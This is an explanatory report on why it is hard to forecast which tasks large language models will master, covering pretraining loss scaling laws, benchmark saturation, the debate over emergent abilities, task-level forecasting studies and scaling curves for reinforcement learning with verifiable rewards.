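# Why it is hard to forecast which tasks AI models will be able to do

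## What is being forecast, and how models are now trained

Forecasting AI capabilities means estimating what a model will be able to do before developers train it. This report covers large language models, which are neural networks that developers first train to predict text and then train further to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. Forecasters have had some success predicting how fast these models improve overall, but much less predicting which tasks the next model will be able to do, partly because of how developers now build them.

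Developers, governments and businesses make decisions that depend on which tasks models will be able to do, so a forecast of average ability alone is of little use to them. Some developers publish safety frameworks, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes in a technical report. In these frameworks, the developer names dangerous capabilities in advance, such as helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, and links tests for them to decisions about developing or releasing a model. Governments have to decide what developers must report, and at what level of capability. Firms that build products around a model have to guess which of its weaknesses the next version will fix.

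### Three questions

A forecaster can ask three questions about future AI models. The first is how capable next year's models will be on average across many tasks. The second is which tasks they will be able to do. For example, they might fix a bug that runs through several files of a large program and prove a mathematical statement that nobody has proved, but misread the values on a chart in a scanned report. The third is when a model will first manage each task. A model's capability profile is the pattern of which tasks it does well and which it does badly.

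An accurate forecast of a model's overall level can still leave its profile very uncertain. Suppose a model completes 50 tasks out of 100, and a forecaster correctly predicts that its successor will complete those and ten more. There are over ten billion ways to pick ten tasks from the remaining 50, and her prediction is consistent with all of them. In practice some tasks are harder than others, and the total would also determine the profile if their order of difficulty stayed fixed, but that order can change when developers change how they train models.

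In early 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, forecast both the overall level of AI capability and which particular tasks models would be able to do. It calculated the overall level by assuming that better algorithms double the effect of a given amount of computation every five months. On that assumption, a tenfold increase in computation, or about 3.3 doublings, is worth some 17 months of algorithmic progress. Adding the ten months left in the year gave more than two years' worth of progress by the end of 2025. This calculation doesn't imply which tasks models will master, so Epoch AI used a sensible rule of thumb for those. It expected models to largely master what they already did with some competence, such as programming and mathematics, and to stay weak at fast visual processing and at keeping a long project coherent.

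It is also hard to predict when a model will become able to do a task, because a small improvement can take it from usually failing to usually succeeding at a task with many steps. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours gives an example in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, last updated in October 2026. If a task takes 20 steps and one error ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). At 99% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time. Yann Dubois, who co-leads a post-training team at OpenAI, described something similar in a 2026 interview, The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*. He said that progress inside the company was fairly continuous, but that around December 2025 its models became reliable enough for staff to trust them with much of their work, which felt like a jump to users. To predict when such a jump will happen,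 a forecaster needs the error rate per step on that kind of task, which an overall score does not provide.

Forecasters can also be right that models will be able to do a task but wrong about when. The 80,000 Hours article predicted in August 2025 that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Models had solved nearly all of the problems by September 2026.

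### How developers make a model

Developers build a model in stages, and their choices at each stage shape its capability profile. They first choose the architecture, which is the design of the network, including how information flows through it and what it can store. They decide how many adjustable numbers, or parameters, the network has, how much text it can take in at once, and whether and in what detail it takes in images, which matters a good deal for the chart. Anyone can inspect these choices if the developer lets people download the finished model, but outsiders have to guess them for a closed model. Dubois said that people usually tell whether a competitor's model is bigger by looking at its price, and he inferred from Anthropic's prices that its models were significantly larger.

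In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text, or token, in a very large body of data. It assigns a probability to each possible next token. An algorithm compares these with the token that really follows and adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable next time, then repeats the process over trillions of tokens. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how developers score the result, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". They give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", take the negative natural logarithm, and average such numbers over a whole text:

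loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token *i*, given the tokens before it)

A model's pretraining loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives each correct token, measured on text it has not seen. Some sources call this log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss. Lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and at one quarter the loss would be 1.39.

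Developers choose how much computation to use for pretraining, how large a network to train, and what data to include, for example how much code. Many add a mid-training phase that gives extra weight to high-quality text resembling what they want from the finished model. Outsiders have seen very little of this. In a rare exception, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published his company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. His counterpart at Anthropic, Jared Kaplan (2026), followed on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

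Outside estimates of computation have also been unreliable. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that people often overestimate how much computation the company's models need, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. A forecaster who put an inflated estimate into a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates computation to loss or score, would have attributed gains from better methods to scale.

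Pachocki holds that developers' other techniques mostly make use of intelligence that pretraining produces. Raschka similarly says that pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives access to it, and the software around the model applies it. If they are right, pretraining loss should be a fair guide to a model's overall ability. It is a poorer guide to how that ability varies across tasks because, as Kaplan points out, the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all.

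Post-training covers all training after pretraining. It usually begins with the model learning to imitate good answers written by people. Imitation cannot take a model past the people who wrote the examples, so developers go on to reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or an automatic check. With an automatic check, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Fixing the bug suits this method well because the program's tests either pass or fail. The proof also suits it if the model writes it in a form that proof-checking software can read. The chart is easy to grade once somebody has decided that recording the true values is worth the trouble and has done it.

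That decision matters more to a forecaster than almost any other, and hardly anyone outside the company sees it. At OpenAI, according to Dubois, separate teams work on separate domains, and perhaps only half of them get their improvements into the final training run for a given release, though the others may catch up in the next one. Few people have the right expertise, so the company prioritises some domains over others, and a domain improves quickly once people start to scrutinise the results. Dubois saw nothing special about code or mathematics that would prevent similar progress in other fields, but he noted that the people who build models use them to write code every day and know less about the mistakes models make in, say, law. On this account, what a model does well or badly depends partly on staffing, and forecasters cannot learn next year's staffing by fitting a curve to past models.

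After training, developers and users still choose how much computation a model uses for each answer, which is called test-time compute. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, or make many attempts and keep the most common result. Dubois describes the gains as roughly logarithmic on some tests, so doubling the computation may bring only a small improvement. More computation helps with the proof, because the model can try an approach, find the flaw and go back. It helps less with the chart if the model misread an axis at the start. Outsiders can study this stage more easily than the training stages, because they can pay for a higher setting and measure the difference. GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.5 Pro, for instance, differ mainly in how much computation OpenAI uses for the answer.

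The last part is the software around the model, which engineers call the harness or scaffolding. It gives the model tools such as a web browser, stores notes, and feeds the result of each action back to the model. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test that uses unfamiliar puzzle games, with a harness that OpenAI had adapted. The same model scored 62.7% with the test's default harness, as the programmer Simon Willison reported on his weblog. The adapted harness preserved the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. The better run also cost less, $19,000 against $26,000. Outsiders can build their own harnesses, but they cannot know what the developer will ship with its next model. When OpenAI launched Astra, for example, its *GPT-6 Astra* also announced a faster version of the company's Codex harness.

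Even outsiders with access to a developer can pass on only part of what they learn. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had unusually close access to Anthropic while researching its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Anthropic had already conceded in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI labs. It now publishes some measures, including how it divides its computation.

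### How the main source of gains has moved

Until about 2023, models improved mainly because developers pretrained larger ones. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, used about ten times the computation of earlier models. It then led the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, for roughly a year, and no model since has led for as long. Developers then scaled models up more slowly for a while. OpenAI released a very large model, GPT-4.5, in February 2025, but it was poorly received. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI itself thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

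In autumn 2024 OpenAI applied reinforcement learning to an existing model, GPT-4o, to produce o1, which reasons at length before it answers. According to 80,000 Hours, GPT-4 had done only slightly better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, while o1 scored 70%, about the same as specialists. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI used the same pretrained model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and attributes 18 months of improvement to post-training alone. The loss figures that OpenAI later released are consistent with this. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that they differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A forecast made in 2023 from pretraining alone would have missed the main source of improvement for most of that time.

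During 2025 and 2026, developers extended reinforcement learning from contest problems to long practical tasks. According to Dubois, OpenAI trained its first reasoning models largely on questions with checkable answers, and around the end of 2025 it managed to apply the same algorithms to messier work. 80,000 Hours says reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training computation in 2024 and now uses most of it.

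Progress in pretraining then sped up again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commentator gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI credits the model to investment in both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

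The labs also changed methods at different times. The blogger nostalgebraist, in a November 2026 note in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argues that the speed-up from large-scale reinforcement learning reached OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic only in late 2025. If so, a forecaster needs to track each company's progress as well as the industry's.

### Benchmarks, and why scores run out

Forecasters track what models can do using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so that people can compare models on equal terms. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how scores rose on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in subjects from history to genetics on which guessing earns 25%. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9% and GPT-4 86.4%. Two years after GPT-4, GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately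 score much above 93%. With scores this close to the limit, the benchmark is saturated, and companies have stopped reporting results on it.

Forecasters have little to extrapolate from when scores are near 0% or 100%. If, as is commonly assumed, the score *p* rises with ability along an S-shaped logistic curve, the curve's slope is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at a score of 50% and about 0.01 at 1% or 99%. A small gain in ability therefore changes the score about 25 times as much at 50% as at 1% or 99%, where the change is easily lost in random variation. On a test of 100 questions, two models with true success rates of 1% and 2% differ by one question on average.

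When a model scores near zero on a benchmark, a forecaster cannot tell from the score whether success is close or years away. o1 could solve hardly any of the FrontierMath benchmark, but in December 2024 OpenAI reported a score of 25% for o3. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier little more than a year after that tier was released.

Including tasks of widely varying difficulty postpones the problem. METR times skilled people on software tasks that take from seconds to many hours, then estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. But once a model solves most of the longest tasks, METR cannot put an upper bound on the estimate. For Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, the estimate was 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66. One task more or less could have moved the result to eight hours or 20, METR's Joel Becker told Lee. METR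 had enlarged its task suite only weeks before, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that even the new suite has relatively few tasks that the latest models cannot do. Longer tasks are expensive to add. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, timing one person on one 160-hour task costs $8,000, and METR may not find anyone willing to do it.

Benchmarks also become less informative with use. Dubois observed that anyone who builds a test has also built a way to generate training data, and developers then train on data of the same type even when they are not aiming at that test. The tasks with the longest record of scores therefore tend to be the ones developers have worked on hardest, so rising scores on them are weak evidence about tasks that nobody has yet turned into a test.

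## Experiments that predict task scores from training compute

Developers cannot afford to train a very large model several times to see what works. They train a series of much smaller models by the same method, measure each one, fit a curve and extend it to the size they want. This works best for pretraining loss, for which the usual formula is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

Here L is the loss and C is the amount of computation used in training. E is the loss that would remain no matter how much computation was used, since nobody can predict every next word of a text. Researchers estimate E, A and a from the small models. Under this formula, each tenfold increase in computation removes the same fraction of the loss above E, which would be 11% if a were 0.05.

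Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) explain where the formula comes from in *Small-Scale Experiments*. A model's loss stays above E because the model has too few parameters and has seen too little text. Each shortage adds an amount to the loss, which shrinks as a power of the number of parameters or tokens, respectively. Training compute, C, is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. If the developer always divides compute between parameters and tokens in the best way, the formula can use C in place of both numbers.

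They also found that the pattern is easy to miss. They fitted it to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with 268 million. When they tried only four combinations of training settings at each size, they saw no trend, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Small models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. A forecaster who tunes the small models badly will therefore extrapolate from a curve that largely reflects tuning errors.

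### From loss to a task score

A forecast of loss does not tell anyone whether a model will answer a chemistry question correctly, so researchers usually add a second step. They first fit the formula above to the model's loss on the correct answers to a benchmark's questions. They then convert that loss into a score with an S-shaped curve:

score = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e^(k(L − M)))

The floor is the score a model would get by guessing, M is the loss at which the score is halfway between the floor and the ceiling, and k sets how steep the curve is. Meta used this method to forecast Llama 3's score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Its small test models covered only the lower part of the S-curve, so Meta added its older Llama 2 models, which were trained with more computation, to fit the upper part.

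The method can predict a model's average score over many tasks very accurately. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) fitted separate curves for 17 tasks and combined them into one overall score. It predicted a score of 0.384 for a larger model left out of the fit, and the model scored 0.387. Errors on single tasks can cancel out in an average, so this result is better evidence that the method can predict a model's overall level than that it can predict which tasks the model will do well.

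The second step causes most trouble when small models can hardly do the task. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the S-curve must then be fitted to scores near zero, which leaves its middle and top undetermined. In a test that assumed the forecaster already had results from more capable models, the S-curve fitted well, but small errors in the first step still made the forecasts poor. The model being predicted lay close to the steepest part of the curve, in the middle of the benchmark's range, where such errors shift the forecast most. For example, if k is 10, the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 100%, an error of 0.05 in the predicted loss shifts the forecast by about 12 percentage points when the true score is 50%, but by less than one point when it is 1%.

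Some researchers fit task scores directly to training compute, without predicting the loss first. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute than those in the fit, with an average error below three percentage points. The fit excluded runs that scored less than five points above guessing because their results were too noisy, so the approach offers little help with a task that no small model can yet do. In a backtest in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), forecasts were useful only when the small models had at least about a hundredth of the target model's training compute.

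### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after training began, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code excluded from the training data. It fitted the loss formula to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the prediction was very accurate.

OpenAI also predicted part of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems in the language Python. It used models with at most a thousandth of the computation and recorded its predictions before training finished. The quantity it extrapolated was the logarithm of the pass rate, averaged over problems:

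−average of ln(pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

where α and k are positive constants. This requires a pass rate above zero for every model and every problem in the fit. OpenAI therefore set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published the curve for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very close. It reported that the other groups came out almost as well, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest.

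A forecaster would most like to know about the 15 problems that OpenAI set aside, since smaller models could hardly solve them. OpenAI also acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict, and gave the example of Hindsight Neglect, a test of whether a model can judge a bet by its odds, regardless of the outcome. Earlier models had done worse on it as they grew larger, so extending the trend would have meant predicting an even lower score for GPT-4, but GPT-4 did much better.

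### How smooth progress produces sudden gains

The earlier example compared two levels of accuracy per step on a 20-step task. The table covers a wider range of accuracies for a 30-step task, where one error again ruins the result.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of errors in 30 steps | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% |

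Raising the accuracy per step from 0.80 to 0.90 halves the number of errors but adds only four percentage points to the share of tasks completed, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 53 points. On a test with 100 such tasks, a model at 0.80 would score zero nearly nine times out of ten, so its developer would see no sign of progress towards the later jump in its score.

Taking logarithms, as OpenAI did, makes the progress visible again. The negative logarithm of the success rate falls from 6.7 to 3.2, 1.5 and 0.3 as accuracy per step rises. But the developer has to measure the success rate first, which takes many attempts when accuracy per step is 0.80, because the model then succeeds only about once in 800 attempts.

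This calculation is central to a dispute about "emergent" abilities. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. They collected dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models trained with less than about 2 × 10²² operations scored close to zero, and those trained with more did much better. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ operations to show a similar improvement.

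Scores that stay flat as models grow can mislead experts. In a test called Word in Context, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be responsible, and proposed training a model that reads text in both directions. Google later got above chance with PaLM, a much larger model that still read in one direction.

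Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers. They used the same kind of calculation as the 30-step example, with the tokens of an answer in place of steps. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under one of two scoring rules. One rule gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first.

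They then tested the idea on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted the wrong digits instead of marking whole answers right or wrong, the same outputs improved steadily with model size. When they went back to marking whole answers but added many more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. Both results suggest that some abilities that seemed absent were present at a level the original tests could not detect.

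Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this argument. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on correct answers was already improving while the scores stayed flat. But they could not use that improvement to predict how large a model would have to be before its scores rose. They also noted that many of the jumps in score occurred on classification tasks, where the model gives a single answer and partial credit does not apply.

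There is also evidence that some jumps remain when scoring gives partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked how models' scores on two broad exams, one in English and one in Chinese, changed during pretraining. It measured accuracy, the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, and the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a model's probabilities and the truth. On all three measures, the models started to improve only once pretraining loss fell below a certain level.

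A possible explanation is that models really do learn some skills abruptly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that intervening on a handful of attention heads let a model perform a skill it had not yet acquired. Attention heads are the components that select which earlier words matter for the next one. The paper also discusses a hypothesis that reconciles such jumps with smooth loss curves. If a model learns many small skills, each suddenly and at a different time, the total loss still falls smoothly. A forecaster could then predict the total loss accurately without knowing which skill the model will learn next.

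A change of metric therefore explains why a score can jump while the model improves steadily, and it gives forecasters something to measure before the jump. They can predict when the jump will happen only if they can also extrapolate the finer measure. The jump still matters to users. A model with an accuracy of 0.90 per step gets 27 of the 30 steps right on average, but it fails to fix the bug in 96% of cases.

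Schaeffer later found that a smoother metric is not enough to make scores predictable, even on multiple-choice tests. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues studied five families of models on twelve benchmarks and measured how closely the results on each question followed training computation. On ARC Challenge, for example, about 90% of questions showed a correlation above 0.75 when they used the log-probability of the correct answer. The share fell to about 40% when they compared the correct answer with the wrong options, and fell further when they marked each answer right or wrong.

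Task scores are hard to predict because they depend on how the model divides probability among the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. It answers correctly if it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, giving each wrong option 0.2, but incorrectly if it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option. Pretraining loss depends only on the 0.4. The Brier score also depends on how the model divides the rest, so using it did not restore the lost predictability. These shifts don't cancel out over many questions, because moving probability between two wrong options matters only when one of them has a probability close to the right answer's. The researchers suggest also forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question, but those probabilities varied by several orders of magnitude, and nobody knew whether this would work.

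### How often task-level forecasts fail

The simplest way to forecast a model's score on a task is to assume that tasks on which models have recently improved quickly will continue to see quick improvement. In 2022 Vance, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, tested this assumption in *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, using Google's published scores for PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Vance compared each task's gain between the 8 and 62 billion parameter models with its gain between the 62 and 540 billion parameter models. The R² was 0.04, so the earlier gains accounted for 4% of the variation in the later ones. Results for two other models, Gopher and Chinchilla, were similar.

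Commenters objected that many of the tasks had only about 100 questions, so their scores were noisy, and that comparing a few models gives very few observations. Vance replied that noise alone would produce a negative correlation. The middle model's score counts towards both gains, so if noise lowers that score on a task, the first gain looks too small and the second too large. A simulation confirmed this. Another commenter argued that if noise lowers the correlation and it still comes out near zero, some real signal must be raising it.

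The lack of correlation may also be due to the S-curve. A task whose scores rose steeply between the first two models may have little room left to improve, while one whose scores were flat may be about to rise. Vance tried to correct for this by converting Gopher's percentage scores to log-odds, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, but still found no correlation. The analysis is good evidence against projecting a task's latest gain forward, but weaker evidence against methods that fit many models at once and use a finer measure than the score.

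In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks to see how often scores followed a simple formula based on loss. They did for 18 tasks, or 39%. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, fluctuated widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

The 39% figure depends on what counts as predictable. Tasks whose scores rose suddenly failed the test, even though an S-curve might fit them well after the rise. But that later fit is little help to a forecaster who has only the flat part of the curve.

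Lourie, Hu and Cho also found that seemingly minor choices could change the result. To compare models trained on different collections of text, researchers have to measure the models' loss on the same text. For a conversational question-answering test, which of two collections looked better depended on whether that shared text was web pages or computer code. Two separate studies had ten tasks in common, and three of those tasks followed visibly different trends in the two studies. Scores on a test of common sense rose and fell as scale increased in one study but followed a clean curve in the other. The studies differed in details such as the model's architecture and the number of answer options. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better techniques may make such forecasts more reliable, and their data came from only two projects.

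### Forecasts that have carried over to later models

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the best score that developers could reach with a given amount of pretraining computation, after whatever post-training they chose. This is easier than predicting what a particular model would score. They gathered scores on six benchmarks for about 7,000 versions of openly available models from 2022 to 2026. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped boundary that 98% of models should fall below, then checked whether the boundary also held for models from the next period.

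On four benchmarks, which test science, professional knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, the share of new models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This means that between 0% and 4% of new models beat the boundary, but it doesn't measure how far they beat it. The standard is also fairly easy to meet. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the S-curve missed the intended share by 2.2 points, while a flat line that ignored computation missed it by 3.6. Each test looked only about three months ahead and covered only amounts of computation that had already been used in the earlier period.

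In a longer check, Zhang and colleagues evaluated another 2,400 models, released up to March 2026, a year after the public leaderboard they had used closed. Nearly all the best results still fell below the old boundaries, except in mathematics.

On the hardest level of a set of competition mathematics problems, the estimated boundary for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, it rose from 15% to 52%.

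Zhang and colleagues' comparison of models before and after post-training suggests why. On MMLU-Pro, models fresh from pretraining already scored close to the boundary. Answering such questions requires stored facts, and larger models kept their advantage. In mathematics, pretrained models scored far below the boundary, so most of what developers could achieve depended on post-training, which the amount of pretraining computation does not measure. Developers were changing post-training quickly in these years, and mathematics suits reinforcement learning especially well because its answers can be checked.

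Another possibility is that the models had seen the test problems during training. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of this in a separate group of 90 models. They checked whether models released after a 2025 mathematics exam did better on it than their scores on older problems would suggest. They found no clear effect, though they could not rule out a modest one.

They also reduced the six benchmark scores to three underlying factors, which together captured about 95% of the differences between models. Only the first factor rose clearly with pretraining compute. This suggests that compute helps predict a model's general level, but that models at the same level differ in their strengths and weaknesses mostly for other reasons.

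Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, tried to find measures more closely tied to particular tasks. They give a model an expert's written solution and record how well the model predicts each next token. They compute 80 measures of this, such as how often the expert's token is among the model's top five guesses, with extra weight on some tokens. This addresses the problem in the 30-step example. Because the expert's text supplies all the earlier steps, the measures can distinguish a model that gets the next step right 80% of the time from one that gets it right 90% of the time, even if neither would ever finish the task alone.

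Patel and colleagues first used a combination of these measures to rank 18 models on difficult reasoning benchmarks. They chose the combination using four benchmarks and tested it on two others. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking, compared with 0.36 for loss on general text. This shows that the measures contain information about specific tasks that loss on general text lacks. However, the 18 models already existed, so the ranking was not a forecast of a future model's performance.

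The second test by Patel and colleagues was closer to a forecast. They took early versions of a single model, OLMo-3-7B, and predicted its accuracy on ten benchmarks after about 18 times more training. Their average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts based on loss and 5.5 for forecasts based on training compute. The new method was the most accurate on five of the ten benchmarks. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, it was off by 6.9 points, while the forecast based on compute was almost exactly right. All ten benchmarks were fairly easy multiple-choice tests. Patel and colleagues have not shown that the method works on hard reasoning problems or on tasks where a model acts as an agent, or that it can predict a large model's accuracy from a small model.

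### The training recipe has to stay the same

All these forecasts assume that the later model is trained in much the same way as the models used to make the forecast. OpenAI trained its small models with the same methods as GPT-4, and Patel and colleagues followed one model through a single training run. Lourie and colleagues (2026) rely on earlier experiments in which models with the same pretraining loss had the same abilities, even when their architectures differed, but only if they were pretrained on the same data.

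*Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (Montgomery, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence of how well predictions hold when the training recipe changes. The researchers fitted curves to versions of two Llama 2 models and applied them to five other models, four of which came from different developers. Of the 15 predictions, 13 were within about seven percentage points of the actual score. But Google's small Gemma-2-2B scored 26 points higher than predicted on common-sense questions. The predictions for the same model were much closer on arithmetic and translation, so the error was more in its relative strengths across tasks than in its overall ability.

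Zhang and colleagues note that a new kind of training or architecture could raise the boundary at a given amount of computation. Forecasters would usually learn of this only afterward, when too many new models beat the old boundary, and researchers would then have to fit a new one.

OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 left out post-training, but this did little harm. The company found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, on average, before and after post-training. A forecaster who assumed this would always be true would have missed most of the later gains in mathematics. Predicting such gains would require similar curves for reinforcement learning, which researchers have begun to fit.

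## Experiments with reinforcement learning: which tasks improve, and how far gains spread

The gains from reinforcement learning depend on which tasks the developer trains the model on and how well the model could already do them. In each round of training with verifiable rewards, the developer picks a batch of tasks that a program can check. The model attempts each task several times, often 8 or 16 in published experiments. The program gives a reward of 1 for a right result and 0 for a wrong one, and an algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely.

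### Why a model learns nothing from tasks it always fails

A common algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task:

advantage of an attempt = its reward − the average reward of all attempts at that task

Suppose the model tries to fix the bug 16 times and succeeds four times. The average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure an advantage of −0.25. The algorithm makes the tokens of attempts with positive advantages more likely and those of attempts with negative advantages less likely. If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the task doesn't change the model.

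A task therefore contributes to training only when the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The table shows how often 16 attempts will include both a success and a failure.

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance that 16 attempts include a success and a failure |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 15% |

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) got better results in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* when they left out tasks on which every attempt had the same reward. They also permanently dropped any problem the model had learned to solve at least 90% of the time. Such filtering can remove many tasks. NVIDIA reports that a newer training method, BroRL, raised the share of tasks kept from 41% to 62%.

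Which tasks a model can learn from depends on its ability before reinforcement learning. In the earlier example of a 30-step task, a model with an accuracy of 0.80 per step succeeds about once in 800 attempts, so about one in 50 batches of 16 attempts includes a success. At 0.90 per step, about half of the batches do. A modest gain from pretraining can therefore let a model improve quickly on a task from which it would otherwise have learned very little.

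Which tasks improve also depends on which ones the developer chooses for training. A model trained on software bugs and formal proofs but not on charts will get better at reading charts only if its gains on the other tasks spread.

### How well a short run predicts a long one

Khatri and colleagues wanted to know whether results on the chosen tasks follow a curve that researchers can extend, as pretraining loss does. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, a GPU-hour being one AI chip running for an hour. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They set 1,000 of the problems aside, and every 100 training steps they measured how often the model solved those. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

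R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the share of attempts that are correct after an amount of computation C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that the share would approach if training went on indefinitely. C_mid is the amount of computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets the slope. In the longest run, B was 1.7, which means that a model has made about 9% of its total gain at a quarter of C_mid and 91% at four times C_mid.

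The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of the run, excluding the first 1,500 hours, and the second half followed it closely. The fitted ceiling was 64.5%. When they repeated a shorter run three times, the ceiling varied by at most 1.5 percentage points in either direction.

These forecasts depend on choosing the right kind of curve. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, the usual curve for pretraining loss, to the same half of the run. The fitted curve had a ceiling of 100%, so a forecaster who relied on it would have expected the model to solve every problem eventually.

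Developers can also raise the ceiling on a model's performance. In one setup, Khatri and colleagues raised it from 52% to 61% by calculating the network's last layer with greater numerical precision. Separate programs generate the attempts and update the parameters, and the two had been computing slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. Changing the formula for the updates, using larger batches, allowing longer reasoning and starting from a larger model also raised the ceiling. Other choices, such as how to average over attempts, mostly affected how fast the model approached it. The effects depend on one another. Once the team had combined its best choices, removing the extra precision made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still hurt a larger one.

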